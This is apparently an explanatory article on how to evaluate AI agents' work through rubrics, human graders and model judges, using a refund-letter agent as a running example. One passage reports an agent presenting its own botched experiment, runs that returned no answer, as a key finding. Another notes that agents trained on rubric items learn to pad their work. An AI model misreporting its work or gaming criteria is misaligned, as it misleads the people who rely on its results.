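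The shop settles on five criteria for the refund agent. The refund must be correct, which the comparison of the whole database checks. The letter must not contain any other customer's personal, order or payment details. It must correctly explain which item the refund covers, how much the customer will get and how the shop will pay. It must state the next steps, including whether to send back the damaged item. Finally, its tone must meet the description above.

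The evaluator should then try the rubric on work whose quality is already known, such as old letters that the shop was happy to send and others that it refused. The evaluator can also deliberately damage a good letter, for instance by pasting in another customer's address, and check whether graders using the rubric reject it. If a good letter fails, a criterion is too strict or irrelevant, and if a bad one passes, the rubric is missing something. Cognition's quality control for FrontierCode includes adversarial testing, calibration and several stages of review.

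Li and colleagues tested whether agents could satisfy their criteria. An AI agent first checked each task and its rubrics for errors, and human annotators removed weak ones. Several agents then attempted each remaining task several times, and a task was kept only if more than 90% of its rubrics were each satisfied in at least one run. In all, 71% of the candidate tasks were kept. The trial is a good way to find impossible requirements, such as a figure that appears in none of the files. But it may also remove tasks with sound requirements that no current agent can meet, and it cannot show whether bad work would fail the rubrics.

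### Turning criteria into a decision

The shop gives each criterion a weight: 3 for the correct refund, 3 for not disclosing other people's data, 2 for the correct explanation, 1 for the next steps and 1 for tone. It marks the refund and non-disclosure as critical. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of criterion *i*, and let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. The weighted score is

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

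The weights add up to 10, so a perfect run scores 10. Three faulty runs show what happens when runs are judged by score alone.

| Criterion | Weight | Good letter that reveals another customer's address | Polite letter with a wrong explanation and no next steps | Correct refund but no letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund (critical) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No disclosure of others' data (critical) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
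| Correct explanation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Next steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The letter that reveals an address fails only on disclosure and scores 7 out of 10, which is respectable in most settings. The shop must still reject it, because a clear explanation and a kind tone don't help the customer whose address was sent to a stranger. The weighted score lets strength in one criterion make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable for next steps and tone but not for disclosure.

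Heavier weights solve only part of the problem. The three lesser criteria are worth 4 points together, so each critical criterion must be worth more than 4 for a letter that reveals an address to score lower than no letter at all. If each critical criterion were worth 5, the letter that reveals the address would get 9 out of 14 and the missing letter 10 out of 14. But averages over many runs would still hide the disclosures. If one letter in ten reveals someone's data and everything else is perfect, the average under the original weights is 9.7 out of 10.

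The remedy is to reject any run that fails a critical criterion, whatever its total. But the run without a letter would still pass, because it discloses nothing. To prevent this, the shop could use Upwork's rule, which counts a job as complete only if the work meets every critical and every important criterion. Each of Upwork's rubrics has 5 to 20 criteria, sorted into critical, important, optional and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid). If the shop classes the explanation as important, it will reject all three runs in the table. The next steps and tone then affect only how highly it rates the letters it accepts.

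Requiring an agent to meet every important criterion can greatly lower its pass rate. If an agent meets each of ten required criteria 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In Upwork's test, Claude completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. One of the failed jobs required no taste. The agent had to pick out the American companies from a spreadsheet of mobile apps, find two to four marketing contacts at each and fill in nine columns.

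Upwork gave these agents no web search or other additional tools, so the figures probably understate what a well-equipped agent could have done. Newer models have since replaced all three. After one round of feedback from an expert, Claude's figure rose to 51.2%, Gemini's to 32.3% and GPT-5's to 33.5%. Upwork didn't let the agents retry the failed jobs without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt alone.

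In JobBench, Li and colleagues apply the all-or-nothing rule to parts of a task. Tasks have about 36 criteria on average, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. In the reporting task, a chain might require the agent to find the lead measurements, notice the missing years and draw a conclusion that the remaining data support. The agent gets the chain's weight only if it meets every criterion in it, so it gets no credit for a correct fact followed by a wrong inference. The task's score is the weighted share of chains the agent completes. The best of 36 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9% in May 2026, though it may have met a far higher share of the individual criteria.

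A third option is to set a high pass mark. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. This rule allows a trivial slip in a long tax return, whereas requiring every criterion would not. But if a task has 20 criteria, an agent can fail any one of them and still pass, even if it is the most important one. A high pass mark therefore works best with a list of critical criteria.

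Because of these differences, scores from Upwork's test, JobBench and DAYJOB aren't comparable, even though all are percentages based on rubrics. An evaluator could raise or lower an agent's score considerably by changing the scoring rule, without changing the criteria or rereading the work. Evaluators should therefore publish the scoring rule with the score.

### Why 65% was a failed task

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports, in which it assesses agents by the standard it expects of its staff. In the October 2026 edition (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new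 employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. They say that if a person had submitted the agents' work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

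The items differ in difficulty, which is one reason a score of 65% doesn't mean that the agents can do about two-thirds of the job. The agents could propose promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. An agent may get most of the easy items on every task without finishing any task.

Another reason is that a single mistake can undo the value of everything built on it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have learned something false, however well Astra had handled the rest. The remaining 35% also takes work to find, because the items an agent missed aren't labelled and a person has to check the whole deliverable before repairing it.

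It is less clear whether 100% is a fair requirement. People's first drafts also come back with comments, and METR's maintainers accepted only about 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. A score of 65% would be easier to interpret if an employee's first attempt had been graded in the same way. The test also has only 11 tasks, all from one organisation with its own house style, and another employer might have accepted some of the work. Still, the test shows whether Epoch can use the agents' work without redoing it, which is what matters to Epoch.

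Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps the test informative about the remaining work, but it also holds down the average score. If an evaluator drops every task once agents can do it, the score can stay flat for years while agents take over more of the job.

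In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch on November 17, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. A ranking of models therefore doesn't establish whether the best one is good enough for a particular employer.

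### What a list of criteria leaves out

Many people who judge work for a living distrust rubrics, because a deliverable can meet every item on a list and still be poor. In one of Epoch's tests, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked to design one in the same style. It crammed in so much information that the chart failed to communicate. The chart would still have scored well on a rubric that required a title, labelled axes and all the relevant data. Epoch's designer made a simple, clean chart, which might have lost a point for leaving something out. The problem gets worse if developers train their agents on the criteria, since the agents then learn to supply the listed items whether or not they improve the work.

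One reply is to write better criteria. A good professional often knows what a client has forgotten to ask and can add it to the criteria. In Surge AI's tax test, Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date preserves a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But if the sale slips past August 2027, she could lose the tax break, because she must have lived in the flat for two of the five years before the sale. In five attempts, GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the deadline, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time. A criterion about the deadline separates these answers, even though Anna didn't ask about it. The example is sound even though Surge AI, which sells data and expert labour to AI developers, has an interest in showing that its experts' criteria matter.

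This reply works only for omissions that an expert can foresee, and nobody could list in advance every way to make a chart confusing. Chained criteria like those in JobBench help with reasoning because they reward the connection between facts as well as the facts, but elegance and good judgement are harder to break into steps. Andrew Rabinovich, who leads AI at Upwork, told an industry conference that more than 90% of the work on the platform is qualitative. He considers verifying such work without a person's judgement a largely unsolved problem, People Managing People reports.

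Another reply is to include the overall judgement in the rubric, with an item such as "the shop would send this letter unchanged". Two graders may well disagree about it, which precise criteria should prevent. It is still worth asking, preferably first, so that the other items don't influence the answer. If a grader wouldn't send a letter that meets every listed criterion, their reason is a candidate for the next version of the rubric. The listed criteria can also catch problems that an overall impression misses, as when a grader would happily send a letter that fails on disclosure.

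The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as design, research and long-form writing, where a rubric is better used to explain a verdict than to reach one. It is much weaker for refund letters, because their purpose is narrow, the shop has seen most of the ways they fail, and a grader who judges by overall impression could easily overlook the worst fault, a stray address, in an otherwise excellent letter.

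## Having people grade the work

A person who reads the refund letters can notice faults that nobody thought to put in the rubric, and can judge whether a letter is clear. But people are slow and expensive, they disagree, and knowing that a machine wrote a letter can change their opinion of it. A careful procedure limits these problems, and Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used one on a large scale at OpenAI in *GDPval*.

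GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals built the tasks from their own work, and each takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote for a possible client. Each task comes with a deliverable made by a professional, and graders compare the agent's version with it. OpenAI published 220 tasks, five for each occupation, and had experts grade the agents' work on them.

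### The steps in order

The evaluator begins by choosing graders who could do the work themselves. GDPval's task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI recruited additional people from the same occupations to grade the work. For the refund letters, suitable graders would be experienced customer-service staff who did not help build the agent.

Next, the evaluator hides who made each piece of work. OpenAI removed the models' names from file names but did not alter style or content, so some graders may still have guessed. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Rewriting the work to disguise its style would have changed what the experts were grading. An easy way to check the blinding is to ask graders, after they give their verdict, who they think made the work. The blinding succeeded if their guesses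 are no better than chance.

Evaluators also need to randomize which of two deliverables a grader sees first and the order of the tasks. Some people favour whatever they read first, and a grader may become stricter or more lenient over a day. Randomizing doesn't remove these tendencies, but it stops them from consistently helping one agent.

Graders then give their verdicts separately and write down their reasons. The evaluator can use these reasons to catch obvious grading mistakes, such as rejecting a letter for omitting an amount that appears in its second paragraph. Developers can use them to see what to fix. From the experts' written reasons, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

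Graders can score particular qualities as well as choose a winner. In *This House Debates AI*, five people independently rated each of 100 anonymised debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. They decided who had won and gave scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. The model won 51.2% of its debates, but its mean score placed it sixth among the 21 debaters.

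Using several graders for each item reduces the effect of one person's mistakes. If each grader is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. The gain disappears if the graders all make the same mistake, such as trusting a wrong figure.

The way to settle a disagreement between graders depends on what they disagree about. If one grader notices a stranger's address in a letter and the other doesn't, the evaluator should look up the address, because a vote could let a real disclosure through. If they disagree about how warm the letter is, the evaluator can reasonably get a third opinion or average the scores. Discussion can also help, but the evaluator should keep the original verdicts, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how hard the work was to judge.

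Finally, the evaluator reports wins, ties and losses separately, along with the number of tasks and graders and how often the graders agreed.

### What the GDPval experts decided

In GDPval, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's version. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

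Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original 2025 results. The experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better. Among OpenAI's own models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

These percentages are less precise than they would be if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, because the nine comparisons on each task all depend on whether that task suits the model. The margin of error on 47.6% is somewhere between about 2 and nearly 7 percentage points either way. The low end would apply if the comparisons were all independent, and the high end if the nine on each task always came out the same, because there would then in effect be only 220 comparisons.

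To measure agreement between experts, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number *H*: 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts on one item is

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

Two experts score 1 if they choose the same winner, 0 if they choose opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one of them declares a tie. The average was 70.8%, which is modest given that two people tossing coins and never declaring a tie would average 50%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Human verdicts therefore become less consistent as agents improve, which is when people most want to know whether an agent matches a professional.

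A win rate also counts all losses the same, however bad the work was. OpenAI showed other experts a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's work and asked how bad they were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% in the worst category, which covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better. The remaining ratings, nearly half, described the model's work as usable but weaker than the professional's.

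By February 2026 the best score had passed the professionals' level. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a top score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties) and 71% for another version of GPT-5.2 (50% wins and 21% ties). Evaluators should state ties because the gap between models can depend on how they are counted. Here it is 10 points if only wins count, 6.5 if each tie counts as half a win, and 3 if ties count as successes. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on a competent professional's answer, so even an excellent agent could not win them all. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

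A score above 50% does not mean that an agent can replace the professional, because the instructions contain the information the agent needs, whereas workers often have to find out what a client wants. GPT-5, which could not ask questions, did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

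*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar test with larger projects, taken from freelance work that clients had already paid for. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, describes 240 projects in 23 domains, including architecture, design and data analysis. Half took the original freelancer more than about 11.5 hours, and a few took far longer, which raised the average to 29 hours. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

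Three graders examine the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the agent's work, and decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. They are told to take the view of a reasonable client, because an expert animator may notice faults that no client would mind, while a careless viewer may miss faults that would make a client refuse to pay. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

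At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, a rate of 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that the freelancers earned. The projects it completed were worth about $290 on average, compared with $600 for the whole set.

Scale AI examined hundreds of failed submissions and sorted the faults into overlapping groups:

| Fault | Share of failed submissions |
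|---|---|
| Work below a professional standard | 45.6% |
| Missing or incomplete parts, such as a truncated video | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistency between files in the same project | 14.8% |

One client wanted the cut of the diamond changed in an existing picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and made two new ones, which looked amateurish and showed rings that didn't match. A program could have detected an empty file, but someone had to look at the pictures to see that the rings were different. The successes were mostly logos, sound effects and other work made from scratch, with a few reports and data projects.

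Some of the early failures may reflect the test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The benchmark's developers later extended the time and installed more programs, but in February 2026 the best rate, from Claude Opus 4.6, was still only 4%. That figure is ten months old, and the Center for AI Safety reports that digital labor automation has increased significantly since the launch.

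### Work with no agreed answer

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use a finished human version as the standard, but much of research has no such version. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed abilities that could speed up AI research. They included two tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

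In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard of quality, since a design can be competent and still not be one that METR wants to run.

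METR's researchers are good judges of usefulness here because they would use the designs themselves. However, it is hard to calculate a rate of progress from verdicts like "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. The task was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, since METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. Experts often disagree about the answer to a philosophical question, but they can judge whether a particular objection to a position is any good. LMCA therefore contains 560 short texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. People rated the arguments, and a model's score depends on how closely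 its ratings match theirs.

The experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, including its correctness, its strength and how central it is to the position. Epoch AI explains that the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the two sets of ratings have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A model that rated every argument too high by the same amount could still score 100, because correlation ignores a constant difference.

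The raters discussed large disagreements and revised their ratings. Four to six people also rated about 50 arguments independently, and the developers used the level of agreement to estimate that the best achievable score is about 85.

For most of the dataset, the standard is one person's judgement. Conceptual researcher Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. There are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, so at most 679 can have a second rating and more than half have only one. A model that reasons well but differs from Cooper about what makes an objection important will lose points. The design's advantage is that people rate the arguments once and evaluators can reuse the ratings for every new model.

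### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

GDPval compares every model with the same professionals, so its win rates give a ranking. If graders compare agents with one another instead, an agent's win rate also depends on its opponents. An agent that beats a weak opponent 80% of the time may be worse than one that beats a strong opponent 55% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each competitor *i* a positive number *s*ᵢ, its strength, and assumes that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

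P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

Suppose the shop is choosing between three versions of its refund agent, A, B and C. Graders prefer A's letter to B's in 30 of 40 comparisons (odds of 3 to 1), and B's letter to C's in 24 of 36 (odds of 2 to 1). If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 6. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or about 86%, though nobody has compared them.

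Now suppose graders do compare them, and A wins only 21 times out of 35, or 60%. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly. The usual method chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely. These strengths also make each version's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Here the strengths are about 2.4 for A, 1.3 for B and 1 for C.

| Comparison | Observed wins for the first | Predicted by the fitted model |
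|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 66% |
| B against C | 67% | 56% |
| A against C | 60% | 71% |

A is still first, but by less than the early results suggested. Evaluators often count a tie as half a win for each side.

The table also shows how to check the model. Large differences between observed and predicted results may be due to chance, or may mean that a single strength can't describe each competitor. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 60% of the time, the model would give all three the same strength and predict 50% for every pair. Such a cycle could occur if A's letters were the clearest, B's the warmest and C's the shortest.

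Strengths are also only relative, since multiplying them all by ten changes no prediction. So a ranking, like the comparisons behind it, sets no minimum standard. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a version of GDPval that ranks models this way, with an AI model as judge. As Brand and Burnham point out, this version cannot show whether any of the models match a professional, because it leaves out the professionals' work.

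### Where human graders go wrong

Graders can credit an attractive deliverable with substance it doesn't have. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as correct calculations, yet Claude came first overall. Clients have good reasons to want tidy slides, so this result doesn't prove that the layout misled graders. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5 to inspect and correct its finished files, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The new instructions also included checking facts, so appearance may explain only part of the gain.

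The remedy is to have graders check facts and calculations first and record a separate verdict on accuracy, as the debate raters did with their 11 dimensions. Separate scores show when work won despite its errors, although graders may still give a report a higher score for accuracy because it looks good. Brand and Burnham could not tell whether the experts in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index judged the work as paying customers would or by its superficial features.

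Graders also approve errors they cannot see. Someone who reads only a refund letter cannot know that the address in it belongs to another customer. GDPval gave its experts the request and the reference files along with the work, so they could at least check for such errors. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by eye or ear. This makes the verdicts more trustworthy but excludes work such as server administration, where a serious fault may be invisible. For such work, evaluators can use deliberately damaged examples to test the graders as well as the rubric. These tests show how many planted errors graders miss but do not help them catch more, and planted errors may be easier to find than an agent's real mistakes.

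Fatigue is a particular risk when each comparison takes an hour. A tired grader may skim the second half of a report or accept a total without adding it up. Shorter sessions would help, and repeating a few items on another day shows whether a grader's standards have drifted. METR did something similar when it included changes that projects had already merged among those its maintainers reviewed. OpenAI recorded how long its experts spent on each item, and a sharp fall in that time could have been a sign of fatigue. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report whether verdicts changed as graders tired, so the size of the effect in GDPval is unknown.

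Graders' tastes differ even when everyone is rested and careful. Grading from a shared point of view, such as that of a reasonable client, removes some of the disagreement. So does discussion of the kind LMCA's raters held, but their estimated ceiling of 85 shows that considerable disagreement remains even with a detailed rubric. This remaining disagreement may reflect real variation among the people the work is for. If 30% of customers find cheerful letters irritating, that figure is more useful to the shop than a unanimous verdict from a panel that debated until it agreed. The evaluator should choose graders who resemble the eventual readers and publish how their judgments split.

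Cost limits all these remedies. An expert's first look at a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Graders are probably faster on a task they have seen before, but experienced professionals earn more than the median.

An evaluator can save money by using a state check to remove failed runs before grading, and by having fewer people grade each task so that they cover more tasks. With money for 660 comparisons, one grader on each of 660 tasks gives a more precise win rate than three graders on each of 220, because results vary between tasks as well as between graders. The evaluator still needs a second grader on some tasks to measure agreement. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI still recommends human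 experts.

### People read the refund letters

The shop asks two of its experienced customer-service staff to grade the 160 letters from the runs that passed the database comparison. They work separately, see the letters in different random orders, and have the customer's order record beside each one. The evaluator also adds ten letters with another customer's address pasted in. At four minutes a letter, the two graders spend about 23 hours in total.

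Both graders accept 112 of the 160 letters and both reject 24, so they agree on 85%. They disagree about the other 24, mostly over whether the letter explains the refund correctly. A manager settles all 24 by looking at the orders, and she accepts eight and rejects 16.

The agent therefore has 120 acceptable letters and 40 unacceptable ones. Four of the 40 reveal another customer's details, and the other 36 explain the refund wrongly. Its success rate across all 200 runs falls from 80% to 60%.

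The count of four disclosures may be too low, because each grader missed two of the ten planted letters, including one that both missed. Ten letters are too few for a precise estimate, since a grader who catches eight of them might catch anywhere from 44% to 97% in the long run. The shop could plant more, but it changes the agent's instructions every week and cannot spare 23 hours of staff time for each new version.

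## Having a model grade the work

An AI model can read 160 refund letters in a few minutes, so the shop could use one to grade every new version of its agent. Evaluators call a model used this way a model grader or an LLM judge. The method began with chatbots. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two chat replies was better, as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. An agent's work is harder to grade than a chat reply because the evidence may be in hundreds of screenshots, a folder of files or a database.

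### What the grader receives and returns

Every model grader receives the task and some record of the agent's work. The evaluator can add a rubric, a reference answer, the customer's records or the log. Anything left out limits the faults the grader can find. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the grading instructions for AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long business projects. The grader receives the task, one rubric item and the submitted files, but not the source files the agent worked from. Artificial Analysis instructs it not to fail an item merely because it cannot check a cited source. This protects agents that cite real sources, but an invented citation can also pass if it looks specific enough. In a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a deliverable with a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

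The grader may return a score, a preference between two deliverables, or a verdict on each criterion. Some evaluators send a separate request for each criterion, so that one verdict can't influence the next. Others ask for all the verdicts in one request. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers long runs on desktop computers, has the grader label every step of a run in a single request. For each step, the grader records which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it or completed it.

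For the refund letters, a short prompt could read:

> You are checking a shop's letter to a customer whose order arrived damaged. You have the customer's request, the order record, the refund record and the letter. Answer each question with "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell", and quote the words that decide it. Accept a statement in the letter only if the records support it. Do not reward length.
>
> 1. Do all personal, order and payment details in the letter belong to this customer?
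> 2. Does the letter correctly explain which item the refund covers, how much the customer will get and how the shop will pay?
> 3. Does it state the next steps, including whether to send back the item?
> 4. Does it apologise for the damage without suggesting that the customer caused it?

Suppose a letter tells a customer that $42 will go back to her card, when the shop has returned $30 to the card and $12 to a gift card. The grader might answer:

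| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer's own details | Pass | Name, address and order number match the order record |
| 2. Explanation of the refund | Fail | "$42 to your card"; the refund record shows $30 to the card and $12 to a gift card |
| 3. Next steps | Pass | "You don't need to return the lamp" |
| 4. Tone | Pass | "We're sorry your lamp arrived broken" |

Ordinary code then applies the shop's rule and rejects the letter, because the explanation is an important criterion. The quotations let a person check a verdict in seconds, and if the model answers "cannot tell", the letter can go to a member of staff.

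A model may give different verdicts on the same work, so some evaluators ask it more than once. *Planner Matters!* (2026) has a model score each run three times as a failure, partial success or success, and takes the most common score. That score matched the majority view of three people on about 88% of 100 runs. Repeated scoring doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time, just as using several human graders doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

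Combining different graders can also correct some consistent errors, and it lets the evaluator choose which errors to avoid. Wang and colleagues ran six grading methods on the same model, GPT-5-mini, and counted their votes. When they accepted runs with at least three votes for success, 90.0% of the accepted runs had succeeded, and they accepted 93.3% of all successful runs. Requiring five votes raised the first figure to 95.1% but lowered the second to 67.4%. A shop that sends letters without further review might prefer the stricter rule, even though it would hold back many good letters.

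### Graders that can investigate

A grader that can only read relies on what the evaluator gives it. Giving the grader tools, an approach often called agent-as-a-judge, lets it open the files, run the program or query the database. If a refund letter contains an unfamiliar address, for example, the grader can look up whose it is.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of grader in *AJ-Bench*, using 516 runs of 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the environment as the agent left it, then let the grader inspect it. They measured the graders' performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted runs that succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs that the grader accepted).

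Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentation slides but less than 2 on one kind of database task, probably because a list of mouse clicks shows little about how a slide looks, while a list of database commands already shows most of what the agent did. Allowing more rounds of tool use also helped, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high.

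Shi and colleagues conclude that their graders with tools beat the best models that only read. Their results support this for DeepSeek-V3.2, but Gemini 3 Pro got an F1 score of 75.1 by reading alone, ahead of GPT-5-mini with tools. A stronger model can therefore partly make up for a lack of tools. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a grader that accepts every run would score 67 if half the runs were successes (50% precision and 100% recall). Several of the models that only read scored lower.

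Even with tools, a model grader can't assess every deliverable. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, the benchmark of professional work, could open deliverables and run Python, but it had no internet access and could not run other languages. Missing fonts changed how some documents looked, and the grader had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 published tasks as ungradable for such reasons.

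### Agreement with experts on professional work

Patwardhan and colleagues trained their grader, based on GPT-5, to compare an agent's deliverable with a professional's, as their experts had done. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, about three-quarters of the way from chance to the 70.8% rate at which experts agreed with each other. Those averages leave out the 12 ungradable tasks. The grader also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which OpenAI would most want to evaluate.

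An earlier version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's ranking of models on the GDPval tasks, used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In the current version, a judge drawn from a panel of three models compares two agents' submissions without knowing which models made them. The results go into Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges sometimes preferring the weaker work. Suppose one agent's work is better in 80% of comparisons and the judge picks the better work 90% of the time. The agent will win 74% of the verdicts (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so a statistical model that ignored the judge's mistakes would underestimate its lead.

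Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 an Elo rating of 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. Elo ratings are a logarithmic version of Bradley–Terry strengths. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so these three models are effectively tied. The margins account for chance variation between comparisons, but not for any preference that all three judges share and experts don't.

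### Early graders of web agents

Model graders of web agents initially accepted too many failed runs. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, then compared 12 model graders with the experts. No grader reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had 83.8% precision but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check rejected a correct answer because it named Acadia National Park in a full sentence instead of giving the name alone.

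These errors distorted the agents' scores in opposite directions. Experts judged that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of the WebArena tasks. Its success rate was 50.0% according to a grader also built on GPT-4o, and 25.6% under the official rules. Side effects were much harder to detect. When a grader built on GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) improved on these graders in *An Illusion of Progress?*, which introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Their grader, WebJudge, first lists the task's key requirements. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones. It uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge matched people's judgments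 on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for an older method that used the same model but read all the screenshots and the agent's final answer.

Selecting screenshots mattered most on long runs. OpenAI's Operator agent often produced more than 100 screenshots. As its runs grew longer, agreement with people fell sharply for the method that read everything and for another that read only the last screenshot, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge with o4-mini reached a precision of 82.0%, but it was now too strict, so it underestimated the agents' success rates.

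### What newer studies of long tasks found

The models in those two studies are now old, and newer ones do better with simpler methods. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs in which agents used 59 phone apps. Two to four graduate students, from a group of nine, separately judged whether each run had succeeded, then discussed any disagreements. Wang and colleagues tested six grading methods with each of five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

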